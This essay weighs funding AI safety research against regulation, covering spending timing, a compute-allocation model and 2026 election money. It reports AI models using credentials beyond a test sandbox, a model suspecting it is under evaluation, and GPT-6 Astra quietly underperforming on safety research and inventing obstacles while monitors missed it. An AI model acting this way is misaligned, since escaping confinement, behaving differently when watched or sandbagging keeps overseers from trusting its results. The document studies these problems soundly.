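Casper and Mindermann match research priorities to seven areas in which governments are likely to make policy. Their list includes these examples:

| Policy area | Research meant to help |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Harder tests of hacking ability, and tools for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Trials of how much a model helps a would-be attacker, and screening of commercial DNA orders |
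| Child safety | Shared filters for training data, and safeguards that survive later changes to a model |
| Mental health | Measures of how often models reinforce harmful beliefs, and gradual releases like clinical trials |
| AI agents | Confinement, live monitoring, and ways to trace an agent's actions |
| Open-weight models | Tests of what a model could do if someone retrained it for harm, and lasting ways to remove dangerous knowledge |
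| Loss of control | Tests that remain reliable when a model suspects it is being tested, and checks on AI systems that supervise other AI systems |

Some of this research would let governments write more precise rules. A trial could show, for instance, that a model doubles a novice's chance of completing a dangerous step, but not how much extra risk society should accept. Casper and Mindermann want scientists, companies and governments to agree on risk thresholds, and that is partly a political choice. A legislature that waits for research to provide the whole answer will still have to make that choice.

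Casper and Mindermann also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They want stronger incentives and accountability as well as better methods, because developers often don't use the ones they have. This counts against putting research first in every area. Casper's view is unsurprising, since he had already argued for early oversight, but the contributors also included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, who took part as individuals.

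Casper and Mindermann find that current science does not adequately cover some severe risks. Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove fairly easily, are only about 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models. More resources for enforcement alone would not give developers a lasting safeguard. Casper and Mindermann therefore gave more space this year to ways of helping society withstand failures, such as fixing vulnerable software faster.

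### When a model suspects a test

The best recent evidence that developers can improve a model's behaviour comes from Anthropic. Testers put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine software, and measured how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of the scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1%, Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Another recent Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, did so in 3.3%.

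A twelvefold drop is impressive, and Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. But 3.1% is not negligible for a system that people use constantly. If a model faced 50 such situations, each with an independent 3.1% chance of crossing the boundary, it would cross at least once about 79% of the time. Real sandboxes should be stronger than the one in the test, which would make the problem rarer.

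Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in a separate test, a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

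The model may have behaved well only because it thought someone was watching, or it may have considered that possibility and behaved as it would have anyway. Researchers can't easily tell which. They would like to compare its behaviour with and without suspicion, but if it suspects a test 96% of the time, 1,000 runs give them only 40 cases without suspicion. If it misbehaved in 3% of those, they would expect about one bad case, too few to distinguish a rate of 3% from 0% or 6%.

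The 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests, so nobody can use one to correct the other. But the 96% casts more doubt on the 3.1% than on the 39% for Mythos 5. The 39% shows that something was wrong with that model, whereas the 3.1% could reflect better behaviour, greater caution during tests, or both. An official deciding whether to approve Mythos 5.2 would want to know how much of the improvement carries over to ordinary use.

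### When AI does the research

OpenAI's 2023 plan and Carlsmith's hope that AI could speed up alignment research both depend on AI systems doing safety research as well as they can. In November 2026, OpenAI published evidence that one of its own systems did safety research less well than it could.

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. To test this, researchers gave it matched coding tasks framed as either safety research or capabilities research. It completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

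The tasks were matched, so greater difficulty in the safety work is unlikely to explain the difference. The difference was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thought that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, so the model may not have been wrong to object. The result is worrying because the model did worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

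On these tasks, the safety framing reduced the model's output by about three-eighths. A slower researcher could still be valuable if thousands of copies worked at once. But if a model also hid flaws in its results or abandoned the most promising ideas, extra copies would not fix that, and people might trust a safety method that nobody had properly tested. OpenAI's experiment measured how much the model completed, so it can't show how often a model does either.

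The discovery counts in favour of alignment research, because a careful comparison revealed a problem that ordinary monitoring had mostly missed. A company that used Astra only for safety research would have had no other work to compare, and might have concluded that the tasks were just hard. Regulators could require the same comparison before a company relies on a model for its safety work, though a model that recognised the comparison might try equally hard on both sets of tasks.

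## What it costs to fund research before knowing what will work

A donor who backs a poor research project loses the grant, and the same money might have bought better research a few years later. Some safety projects also help developers build more capable AI. Both problems weaken the argument for funding research first. That argument treats early funding as much safer than early rules because the donor would lose little beyond the grant.

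### Waiting until the problem is clearer

Ducey did not want to regulate AI before people knew what they were dealing with. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* (Bouchard, 2025), an Effective Altruism Forum post, had the same doubt about funding research. The commenter thought that in five to fifteen years, scientists may understand much better how to build human-level AI. A few researchers might then learn more about safety with a single $1 million grant than they would today with the entire fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. The commenter doubted that anyone would have learned much about advanced AI if funders had spent 1,000 times as much thirty years ago on symbolic AI, which relied on hand-written rules.

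The comparison holds only if advanced AI turns out very different from today's. Research on current models also has an immediate use, because hundreds of millions of people rely on them. A donor who funds tests of whether a chatbot can help someone make a virus will learn something useful even if the next generation of AI works differently. The objection is much stronger against theoretical work on systems nobody has designed.

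Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, made a more careful version of the argument when the field was tiny. In a survey, the median expert gave roughly human-level AI an even chance by 2040, and the median leading AI researcher gave it an even chance by 2050. Ord therefore expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. That far ahead, people could easily work on the wrong danger or the wrong remedy, or struggle with something later tools would make easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later.

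He wanted people to spend the early years recruiting, learning skills, raising money and choosing a direction, because these keep their value when plans change. An hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. He still thought some early research was worthwhile, to find out whether a risk was credible and to win the subject academic respect. Some research also has to happen in sequence, though he was least certain how much this mattered.

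The record since 2014 is mixed. MIRI's research push failed, much as one would expect from Ord's argument. But the 2017 experiments with simulated backflips, which must have looked just as premature, led to methods that most chatbots now use. Anyone who had put off specific research for 25 years would have missed every AI system in use today.

The usual argument against waiting is that money can't buy experienced researchers at short notice. If it takes five years to train someone to lead a project, a donor who starts in 2030 will have no new project leaders until 2035, however large the grants. Donors also learn from early projects what to fund next, and new organisations need time to learn what they are good at. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, adds that young people are choosing their careers now and that a dollar spent in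 2028 won't reach them in time.

### Saving for an intelligence explosion

Some people who expect AI to transform the world soon also favour waiting. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 podcast, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that large donors should keep most of their money until AI systems are rapidly building better AI systems. Until then they could invest it, perhaps growing it to 10 to 100 times the original amount. They could then use AI systems as researchers instead of hiring people, and would no longer have to wait years for people to be trained.

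Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable grants, replied in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that other future donors own AI shares too. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of this year's philanthropic funding. If everyone's AI wealth grows tenfold, that donor will have $10 billion, but this might be only 1% of the $1 trillion that philanthropists give away each year. Manifund thought a large donor should give away 30–50% of their current philanthropic budget by the end of 2029, compared with the 5% in MacAskill's draft. Having a smaller share of the total matters if the best projects will by then have all the money they can use, though it isn't bad in itself.

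The decision also depends on how human and AI research combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, from 2025, contrasts two simple possibilities. Suppose human expertise contributes 10 and AI contributes 100. If the contributions add, raising human expertise to 12 increases the total from 110 to 112, which is hardly worthwhile. If they multiply, because people must direct and check the AI's work, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,200. Early spending on human experts looks far better in the second case.

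Waiting is a particular problem for alignment research because the donor would be asking AI systems to work out whether people can trust AI systems. That plan looks risky, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse on safety tasks without disclosing it. Somebody has to do enough alignment research beforehand to make the AI systems doing the later research reliable. MacAskill himself worried that good philanthropy may require years of practical experience that AI thinking can't shorten, and he thought the case for waiting was much weaker for small donors.

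Formal models haven't settled how fast funders should spend. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were spending at most 3% at the time. In the model behind *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate is at most 5% even if advanced AI arrives soon. Ignoring investment returns, a fund that spends 5% a year takes over 13 years to use up half its money, while one that spends 35% takes less than two. Because the results differ so much, donors probably shouldn't rely heavily on either.

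### What Google DeepMind puts off

AI companies also have to decide which research can wait. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this for dangers that could badly harm humanity. The evidence dilemma applies to research too, because safeguards developed too early may prove unworkable or unnecessary. DeepMind therefore works on dangers that could arise from improvements it can foresee, and defers the rest until there is more evidence about the AI abilities that would cause them.

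It deferred three main problems:

- An AI system's goals might drift as it forms new ideas while working.
- A system might edit its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.
- Superintelligence would probably have dangerous abilities that nobody has thought of yet.

The paper did not put off addressing the danger of AI systems doing the same kind of AI research that people do. It described powerful AI as plausible by 2030, and therefore also prioritized safeguards that developers could add to existing systems at short notice.

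This applies option value to research, and it is worthwhile only if the company notices each danger in time. Shah and colleagues rely on AI improving without large jumps as developers gradually add computing power and research effort. Gradual improvement can still be fast. If each small step takes a year, researchers have a year to react to it, but if AI systems speed up AI research until each step takes a month, they have only a month. DeepMind proposed using AI to speed up safety research as well. It expected the two kinds of research to accelerate at similar rates for the foreseeable future, but found it hard to say what would happen after that.

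DeepMind's approach defers the problem of goal drift partly because Shah and colleagues expected AI systems to remain much worse than people at learning new things on the spot. They cited ARC-AGI, a test of this skill that its designers meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. But OpenAI's o3 had already done well on that test in December 2024, four months before DeepMind published its approach. A good score doesn't prove that a model's goals will drift, but it weakens this reason for deferring the problem. Anyone who defers a problem needs to keep checking the reasons for it, and Shah and colleagues do recommend continuing to monitor this ability.

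### Twice the time or eight times the money

A LessWrong post from December 2024 offers a simple way to compare extra research money with extra time. It measures alignment progress, A, by the time available before superintelligence, T, and the number of trained researchers, N:

A = T × √N

Twice as much time gives twice as much progress, while twice as many researchers give only √2, or about 1.4, times as much, because many of them will have similar ideas. A longer version of the formula also lets researchers become more productive as AI improves:

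A = √N × ∫ f(t) dt, from the start to T

Here f(t) is how productive alignment work is at time t. In the short version it is constant.

Suppose governments slow AI down enough to double the time available for research, and this doubles the number of trained researchers. Progress would then be 2 × √2, or about 2.8, times as great. To match that through funding alone, donors would need to fund eight times as many researchers, since √8 is also about 2.8. The post put current safety spending at up to $0.2 billion a year, so this would cost up to $1.6 billion a year. Its guess was that doubling the time might require a ten-year delay and cost AI companies $5,000 billion in expected value. Even 20 years of the extra research would cost at most $32 billion, less than 1% of the companies' loss.

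The square root is a guess, which the post openly calls a very rough estimate. Other guesses lead to very different budgets:

| Progress from doubling researchers | Progress from doubling time and researchers | Funding increase that would match it | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | 4.0 times | 4 times | $0.8 billion |
| 1.7 times | 3.4 times | 5 times | $1.0 billion |
| 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 8 times | $1.6 billion |
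| 1.2 times | 2.4 times | 32 times | $6.4 billion |

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, gives a reason to expect the lower rows for many new researchers. AI is rapidly taking over running experiments, which leaves people with the harder job of turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. Africa thinks AI is unlikely to replace that judgement within 18 months. If so, hiring another hundred people to write code will achieve little, but hiring a few more researchers with excellent judgement could achieve a lot.

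Even the $6.4 billion in the last row is tiny compared with $5,000 billion. A bigger problem is the assumption that eight times the money buys eight times the researchers. Philanthropists expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, nine times the post's figure for safety spending, but nobody can have trained nine times as many researchers in two years. The post also gives no estimate of how much progress would be enough. Making 2.8 times the progress that researchers are on course to make won't solve alignment if it needs ten times.

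### When safety work makes AI more capable

Misdirected research is worse than wasted if it helps developers build dangerous systems sooner. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such side effects "capabilities externalities" and gives truthfulness as an example. A model can give more true answers because it knows more, which also makes it more capable. Researchers who want a clearer gain in safety could work on honesty, or on calibration, which means matching a model's confidence to how often it is right. The paper also asks safety researchers to report how their work affects both capabilities and safety.

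Donors can't rely on safety scores to identify projects with this problem. *Safetywashing* (2024) points out that results on many safety tests rise and fall with general capability, so a developer may improve its score by making a more powerful model. It proposes designing tests that don't track general capability. Researchers also have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when a grantmaker is paying for safety. If money grows faster than donors' ability to judge projects, more of it will probably go to capability work labeled as safety work.

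Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest example of spillover, because its commercial success gave companies more reason to build larger models. But the method also made models better at following instructions and refusing harmful requests, so it's hard to say whether the world would be safer without it.

One LessWrong user suggested that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to build up the extinction-risk field. If those companies are counted among the results, the user thought, such efforts have probably done much more harm than good so far. But the user also reported that among alumni of MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, about eight work in safety jobs for every one in a capability job.

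Defenders of funding often reply that safety research is too small to speed up AI much. If a fifth of this year's $1.8 billion ended up advancing AI capabilities, that would be $360 million, or about 0.05% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are investing. The typical grant therefore probably does little to speed up AI, but a rare good idea could do more, because every company can copy a training method once it's published, however little it cost to develop.

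### Where the computing power should come from

Safety researchers also need chips that a company could use for other work. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how one AI laboratory should divide its computing power. The model covers the period from when AI can automate programming to when AI outperforms the best human experts.

At what Gan calls full speed, the laboratory gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. It finishes in 18 months, and its total computing power doubles every six. The model then works like this:

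- **Capability.** The pace of progress rises with the square root of the computing power in capability research, and a stronger model does research faster. Halving the research share cuts the initial pace by about 29% and delays the finish by 4.1 months.
- **Safety knowledge.** Half the learning at full speed needs no dedicated computing power, for instance because staff learn from models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth.
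- **Danger.** Each month with a capable model carries some risk, because the model has repeated chances to do harm. Each step up in capability carries a further risk, however long the step takes.

Safety knowledge, S, reduces both risks in the same proportion:

danger per month = (risk per month + risk per step × pace) × e^(−S)

At full speed, S grows by about 0.086 a month, so new knowledge halves the danger roughly every eight months. H is the total danger over the whole period, and the chance of a catastrophe, in which people permanently lose control of AI, is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is about 1.39, which gives a 75% chance.

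A regulator wants to reduce this chance but faces two limits. In the main example, customers can lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late. If customers give up the computing power, these are the results:

| Share of computing power for safety research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75.0% |
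| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Over a third at first, falling in stages to 5% | 51.0% |

In the model, safety work is more effective when done early because it reduces all the danger still to come. Customers also lose less, because the laboratory has less computing power and weaker models to offer them at the start. The best plan cuts H by almost half. If the original chance is 25% instead of 75%, the same proportional cut in H lowers it to about 14%.

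Gan assumes that safety research works, so these results don't show that it does. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters also judged that a much more careful approach would reduce the chance to 40%. Gan treats that approach as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to have that effect. If the pause reduced the chance only to 50%, the best customer-funded plan would leave it at 58% instead of 51%.

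The model's conclusion that it is better to act early also conflicts with the idea that money buys more later. Gan's main example assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its findings are equally useful for stronger models. Safety's share could rise over time relative to customers' share only if research became more than about three times as productive during the 18 months, and it might not rise even then. Ord's factor of ten would meet that condition, but he was comparing work done decades apart.

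The regulator also has to decide whether to take computing power for safety from customers or from capability research. Moving a percentage point from capability research reduces danger about 25% more than moving one from customers, because it gives researchers more time to learn before dangerous systems arrive. But it also delays the finished system, and its benefits to customers, by about three days.

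The loss from that delay depends on what happens to the capability researchers' chips afterwards. If the laboratory can give them all to customers, customers end up with 95% of the computing power and lose a lot from any delay. Gan finds that customers then lose less by funding the safety work themselves. If none of the chips can serve customers, their share stays at 45%, they lose much less from delay, and capability research should contribute too. The break-even point is 63.5%. With a much larger safety budget, capability research becomes the better source in either case, because customers have little left to give up.

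The answer also changes if the laboratory already devotes more than 64% of its computing power to capability research. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. On that basis, Gan thinks Anthropic should free up computing power for extra safety research by slowing its capability work. But the 73% also includes free users, internal use and some safety research, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

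### Choosing before anyone knows how well research works

A regulator would have to divide the computing power before knowing how productive safety research will be. Gan estimates the loss from not knowing this using a method called minimax regret. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice someone could have made knowing the facts.

Suppose rule A is ideal if research proves productive, but leaves the risk 8 percentage points higher than necessary if it doesn't. Rule B leaves the risk 3 points too high in the good case and 2 in the bad one. The largest regret is 8 points for A and 3 for B, so the regulator chooses B. This method doesn't require estimating how likely each case is.

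Gan considers 13 versions of safety research. In some, research is more or less productive than in the main example, or its findings become less useful as models improve. In others, danger continues after the laboratory finishes, or safety work also advances capability. The regulator must choose one fixed split that stays within both limits in every version. If customers can use all the freed chips, the best choice is 50% for capability research, 14.5% for safety and 35.5% for customers. Five of the 13 versions show how it performs:

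| What safety research turns out to be like | Risk at full speed | Risk under the fixed split | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main example | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0 points |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0 points |
| Early findings lose half their protection by the end | 87.4% | 77.1% | 0 points |
| Also advances capability | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 points |
| Also advances capability, and learns faster as total computing power grows | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.9 points |

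In the ten versions without capability spillover, regret is at most 0.28 points at every budget Gan tried. The regulator knows in advance which splits fit the budget, and the best split is nearly the same whether or not research is productive. This looks like strong support for funding research before knowing what will work.

Zero regret is weaker support for funding research early than it looks, because it means only that no other split Gan considered would have reduced the risk further. When research is a quarter as productive, the regret is zero even though the extra safety work lowers the risk by only about one percentage point and customers still lose more than a tenth of their services. A regulator who knew that research was so unproductive, and that the risk was 97.9%, would surely want to stop development, but Gan's model requires every laboratory to finish within a year of its original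 date.

Most of the regret from spillover comes from funding too little safety research, rather than from faster progress. Gan assumes that computing power in safety research advances capability a fifth as much as the same amount in capability research. Under the fixed split, this speeds up progress by just under 2% and raises the risk only from 58.1% to 58.7%. But customers also get better models sooner, so they lose fewer services than the regulator was willing to accept. A regulator who had expected this would have funded more safety research and brought the risk down to about 53%.

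Finding out beforehand whether safety work advances capability would eliminate the largest regret in this example, but learning whether the work is weak would not reduce that regret. Donors and regulators therefore have a good reason to measure this spillover, though companies don't yet keep the records needed to do so. Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety, using approximate labels for a single week.

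Gan's model leaves out or simplifies a good deal:

- There is only one laboratory. Its rivals appear only as the 12-month limit on delay and never react to what it does.
- Total computing power grows at the same rate whatever the regulator decides.
- Lost services have no price, so the model can't show who would bear the cost in money.
- In the main example, the danger ends when the laboratory finishes. If it continues at full strength until further research reduces it, the fixed split leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.
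- Gan searched a limited set of plans, and a better one may exist.
- The model doesn't compare different kinds of regulation, such as a limit on risk with a fixed share for safety.

None of the 13 versions covers research that produces no knowledge, which is the case donors fear most. Gan proves separately that moving computing power from capability research to useless safety research raises the danger whenever each month with a capable model carries some risk. The laboratory spends longer with dangerous systems without learning anything. If it takes the computing power from customers instead, the danger stays the same and customers get worse service.

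## Whether funding research delays regulation or helps it

Funding safety research can delay regulation only if the two compete for something scarce, such as money, skilled people, or the attention of politicians and voters. *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?*, a December 2024 post, grew out of an argument about this. Its writers had drafted an open letter asking for alignment funding, and a reader objected that stopping dangerous AI was a better cause. They replied that they saw "little conflict" between the goals. They admitted that this answer was boring and wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks a pause is so much more important that asking for research money distracts from it.

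### Herd and cousin_it

*How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) took up the same question that November. Seth Herd and the pseudonymous cousin_it privately exchanged statements, revised them in response to each other, and published the final pair when both agreed to stop. They wrote that, unlike in their previous debate, they had convinced each other on many points.

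cousin_it's position is that people undervalue activism to slow AI down, according to Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), a summary by an AI model. AI companies move faster than the society around them, and cousin_it would shift some money towards activism. The example is Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner, who never worked on car technology but helped to make cars safer.

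Public pressure can work when a remedy already exists. Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked car makers for neglecting safety features that engineers knew how to build, and Congress passed a car safety law the next year. Campaigners can make the same complaint about AI developers who don't filter child abuse material out of their training data. But nobody has a comparable safety feature for a system cleverer than its makers, so activists would be asking for time to invent one.

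Herd thinks the answer depends on the project, and that broad arguments for one cause or the other can't settle it. He built simple mathematical models for comparing projects and linked a spreadsheet in which readers can enter their own estimates. Some invented numbers, which are not Herd's, show why this is useful. Suppose a donor has $1 million and four places to put it:

| Project | Chance that it succeeds | Fall in the risk of catastrophe if it does | Expected fall |
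|---|---|---|---|
| A new test for hidden goals in AI models | 5% | 0.2 percentage points | 0.01 points |
| One more team on a crowded research topic | 5% | 0.02 points | 0.001 points |
| Lobbying for a bill that is a few votes short | 2% | 0.3 points | 0.006 points |
| A march with no particular demand | 2% | 0.03 points | 0.0006 points |

The best research project beats both kinds of activism, but lobbying for the bill is six times as good as the weaker research project. A donor who chose research as the better cause and then picked a project carelessly could easily do worse than one who chose activism. Lobbying would rank first if its chance of success were 4% instead of 2%, and I doubt that anyone can tell those two chances apart.

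Herd and cousin_it recommended urgent work on both, and on better models for choosing between them. Herd's own top priority is to find out whether today's alignment results predict anything about superhuman systems, which people currently judge largely by "vibes". Carlsmith calls this kind of work risk evaluation. If the results carry over to stronger systems, alignment grants are worth more than sceptics think, and if they don't, the case for slowing down gets stronger. The 2024 post reached a similar conclusion, and suggested funding research into why the best-informed experts disagree so much about how hard alignment will be.

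### Money and the 2026 elections

Spending on the American elections of November 2026 gives some idea of how much money politics takes from research. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on candidates by mid-October. That is about 2% of what philanthropists expected to give to AI safety over 2025 and 2026. Even if every dollar had come out of research budgets, researchers would hardly have noticed. However, the $48 million excludes spending on lobbying and policy institutes.

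Much of the money probably would not have gone to research anyway. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving after he saw the early fundraising of Leading the Future, a super PAC set up by technology executives and investors. (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) He feared that politicians would be too frightened of it to speak about AI. American law also bars charities from supporting candidates, so a foundation can't move a research grant into a campaign. But Eliosoff is active in New York's effective altruism community, which also supplies donors to alignment research, and some of its members may well have had to choose between funding research and funding campaigns.

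Leading the Future, a PAC, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the PAC had spent only $28.4 million and had received no new donations in the previous quarter. It and its affiliates had just over $20 million left. The amounts spent and remaining add up to about half of the launch figure, so some of the original money was probably promised but never paid.

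Its largest expense was $8.2 million to oppose Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, then endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The group even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

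On the other side, Guardrails Alliance, which technology workers support, had raised $11.7 million. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave a further $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. After the vote, Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs had lost. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

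That claim comes from the winning side, and the evidence for it is weaker than it sounds. Candidates lose for many reasons, and a party having a bad year loses seats no matter who paid for its advertisements. The elections do show that the industry's early spending didn't scare its opponents out of politics, and that spending may have drawn in donors like Eliosoff. Passing a law is harder than winning elections. Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation will need 60 votes in the Senate, and some Democrats have warned that Guardrails Alliance, by opposing some of their colleagues, could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate.

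### People who stay and people who quit

Alignment research is short of people more than money. Coefficient Giving reports more good projects than people to work on them, and companies, government institutes and outside auditors all need the same engineers who can build tests for hidden goals. If auditing becomes compulsory, it will take some of these people away from research, at least until more are trained. They will still contribute to safety, because a good auditor will learn a lot about which tests work.

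There is sharper disagreement over whether worried employees should leave the AI companies. According to Vitalik Buterin's summary, SURA, the strategy Scott Alexander criticised, asks them to quit at once and explain their concerns to governments and the press. One answer in the exchange between Herd and cousin_it is that ideally fewer than 5% of the companies' alignment staff would quit publicly, along with a larger share of their capability staff. In a team of 25, about the size of OpenAI's Superalignment team at the end, that would be one person. Herd objects that if all the worried employees left, only the optimists would remain.

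Mowshowitz thinks quitting while raising the alarm obviously works, and considers Daniel Kokotajlo a good example. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, now runs the AI Futures Project, and still gets invitations to speak to employees of AI companies, according to *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026).

But people who stayed at OpenAI also had an effect. Greg Brockman, the company's president, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future, partly because his staff revolted. The donation nearly equalled the super PAC's total spending by mid-October. Hashim and Irwin say their newsletter's reporting reportedly fuelled the revolt. Researchers who stay can also give money, and Curi's list of donors includes one at OpenAI and another at Redwood Research. These examples don't show whether 5% is the right number, but they suggest that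 a company's critics get more done when some are inside and some are outside.

### When safety work hides the danger

Political attention is the hardest of the three to measure. A government that has paid for research may feel that it has dealt with the problem. By February 2025, for example, Britain had funded its institute generously but had not made developers report to the institute. Britain might have passed no law even if the institute had not existed. The institute's tests also helped change Frazier's mind about oversight.

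The 2024 post argues that asking for research money is easier than asking for regulation, because AI companies were fighting regulation and winning, while the $1.6 billion a year it proposed for alignment was about 0.2% of the US military budget. Politicians don't always treat research funding and regulation as alternatives. At its first meeting in October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, a US government group, commissioned a report on AI risk and assigned an official, Emil Michael, to set up incident reporting.

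Herd and cousin_it also discuss the more troubling possibility that some alignment work does harm by hiding evidence of misalignment. If researchers fix small, visible failures but not their cause, the public gets fewer warnings and has less reason to demand caution. Hashim and Irwin's account of the elections fits this worry. They think Leading the Future failed above all because it did not foresee that AI systems would go rogue and that voters would react. Without those incidents, its spending might have had more effect.

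Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments restrain AI in time, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if they do and 40% if they don't. The overall chance is 25%. Different kinds of alignment work then have very different effects:

| What the work does | Chance of restraint | Effect on the danger itself | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | None | 25% |
| Removes visible failures only | 30% | None | 31% |
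| Removes visible failures and some of the cause | 30% | Falls by a quarter | 23% |
| Reveals a hidden danger that nobody can fix | 60% | None | 22% |

In this example, research that removes warnings the public would otherwise get has to reduce the danger itself by about a fifth to avoid doing net harm. Research that uncovers problems helps even when it solves none of them. OpenAI's discovery that GPT-6 Astra did worse on safety tasks without disclosing it is research of this kind. Anthropic's improved sandbox results are harder to classify, because the newer model may have behaved better only while being tested.

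Someone worried that alignment research delays regulation might hold back some of the work, let the warnings happen, and finish it at the last minute. One reply is that this would be dangerous because nobody could tell when the last minute had come.

I find the reply convincing. Nobody knows how much time will be left after a warning, and it may be too little for research that takes years. The warning itself may kill people. It may also frighten a government into passing a bad law, as Winter and Bullock fear.

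Withholding the work is also unnecessary if researchers can repair a fault and still tell people about it. A reporting rule could require developers to disclose how a model behaved before and after the repair. A test result in a government file won't alarm voters as much as an AI agent breaking into a company, but legislators would know the danger had existed and could ask whether the repair had removed the cause.

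### Rules that require research

Regulation can also increase the amount of research. Gan notes that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's rough estimate that 6% of its research computing power went to safety suggests that this target is far off, though ethical use covers more than Anthropic was counting. The call isn't binding, and a law requiring such spending would have to be less vague than OpenAI's promise of 20%.

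The AI Futures Project's 2026 plan would set minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research. It would also limit which model a company may use for its research and cap the risk allowed each month.

If a law reserved at least 45% of a company's computing power for customers and at least 15% for safety research, at most 40% would be left for capability research. The rule would therefore fund safety work and slow capability work at once, which is presumably part of its appeal to a group whose leader doesn't believe anyone can safely scale AI. Semafor reported that the group also wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research. The monthly ceiling would be much harder for a regulator to administer than the shares, because somebody would have to estimate the risk.

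The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has proposed a conditional rule. Officials would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, incentives would encourage it to move resources out of that research. It could move them into serving customers and building new applications, or into research that makes automation safer, either by improving the models or by helping society withstand failures.

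Unlike a permanent one-third share, this approach costs nothing if the danger never appears. But a company could respond by selling more of its product and doing no extra safety research. That would still slow the risky work, but a government that wanted answers about alignment would have to fund the research another way. The thresholds also depend on tests, and research that began only after a bad result might begin too late.

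### How an inspector could tell the difference

Gan cites work showing that governments can detect and count computing power, that chip monitoring can verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. It is harder to tell safety research from capability research, because both involve training and running models, and genuine safety research can make a model more capable.

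A company might train a model on programming tasks in which it is possible to cheat. Its researchers may want to know why models cheat, or they may want a model that programs better. The chips, the electricity and most of the code could be the same in either case. To tell the difference, an inspector would need to know what question the researchers were asking and what the company did with the answer.

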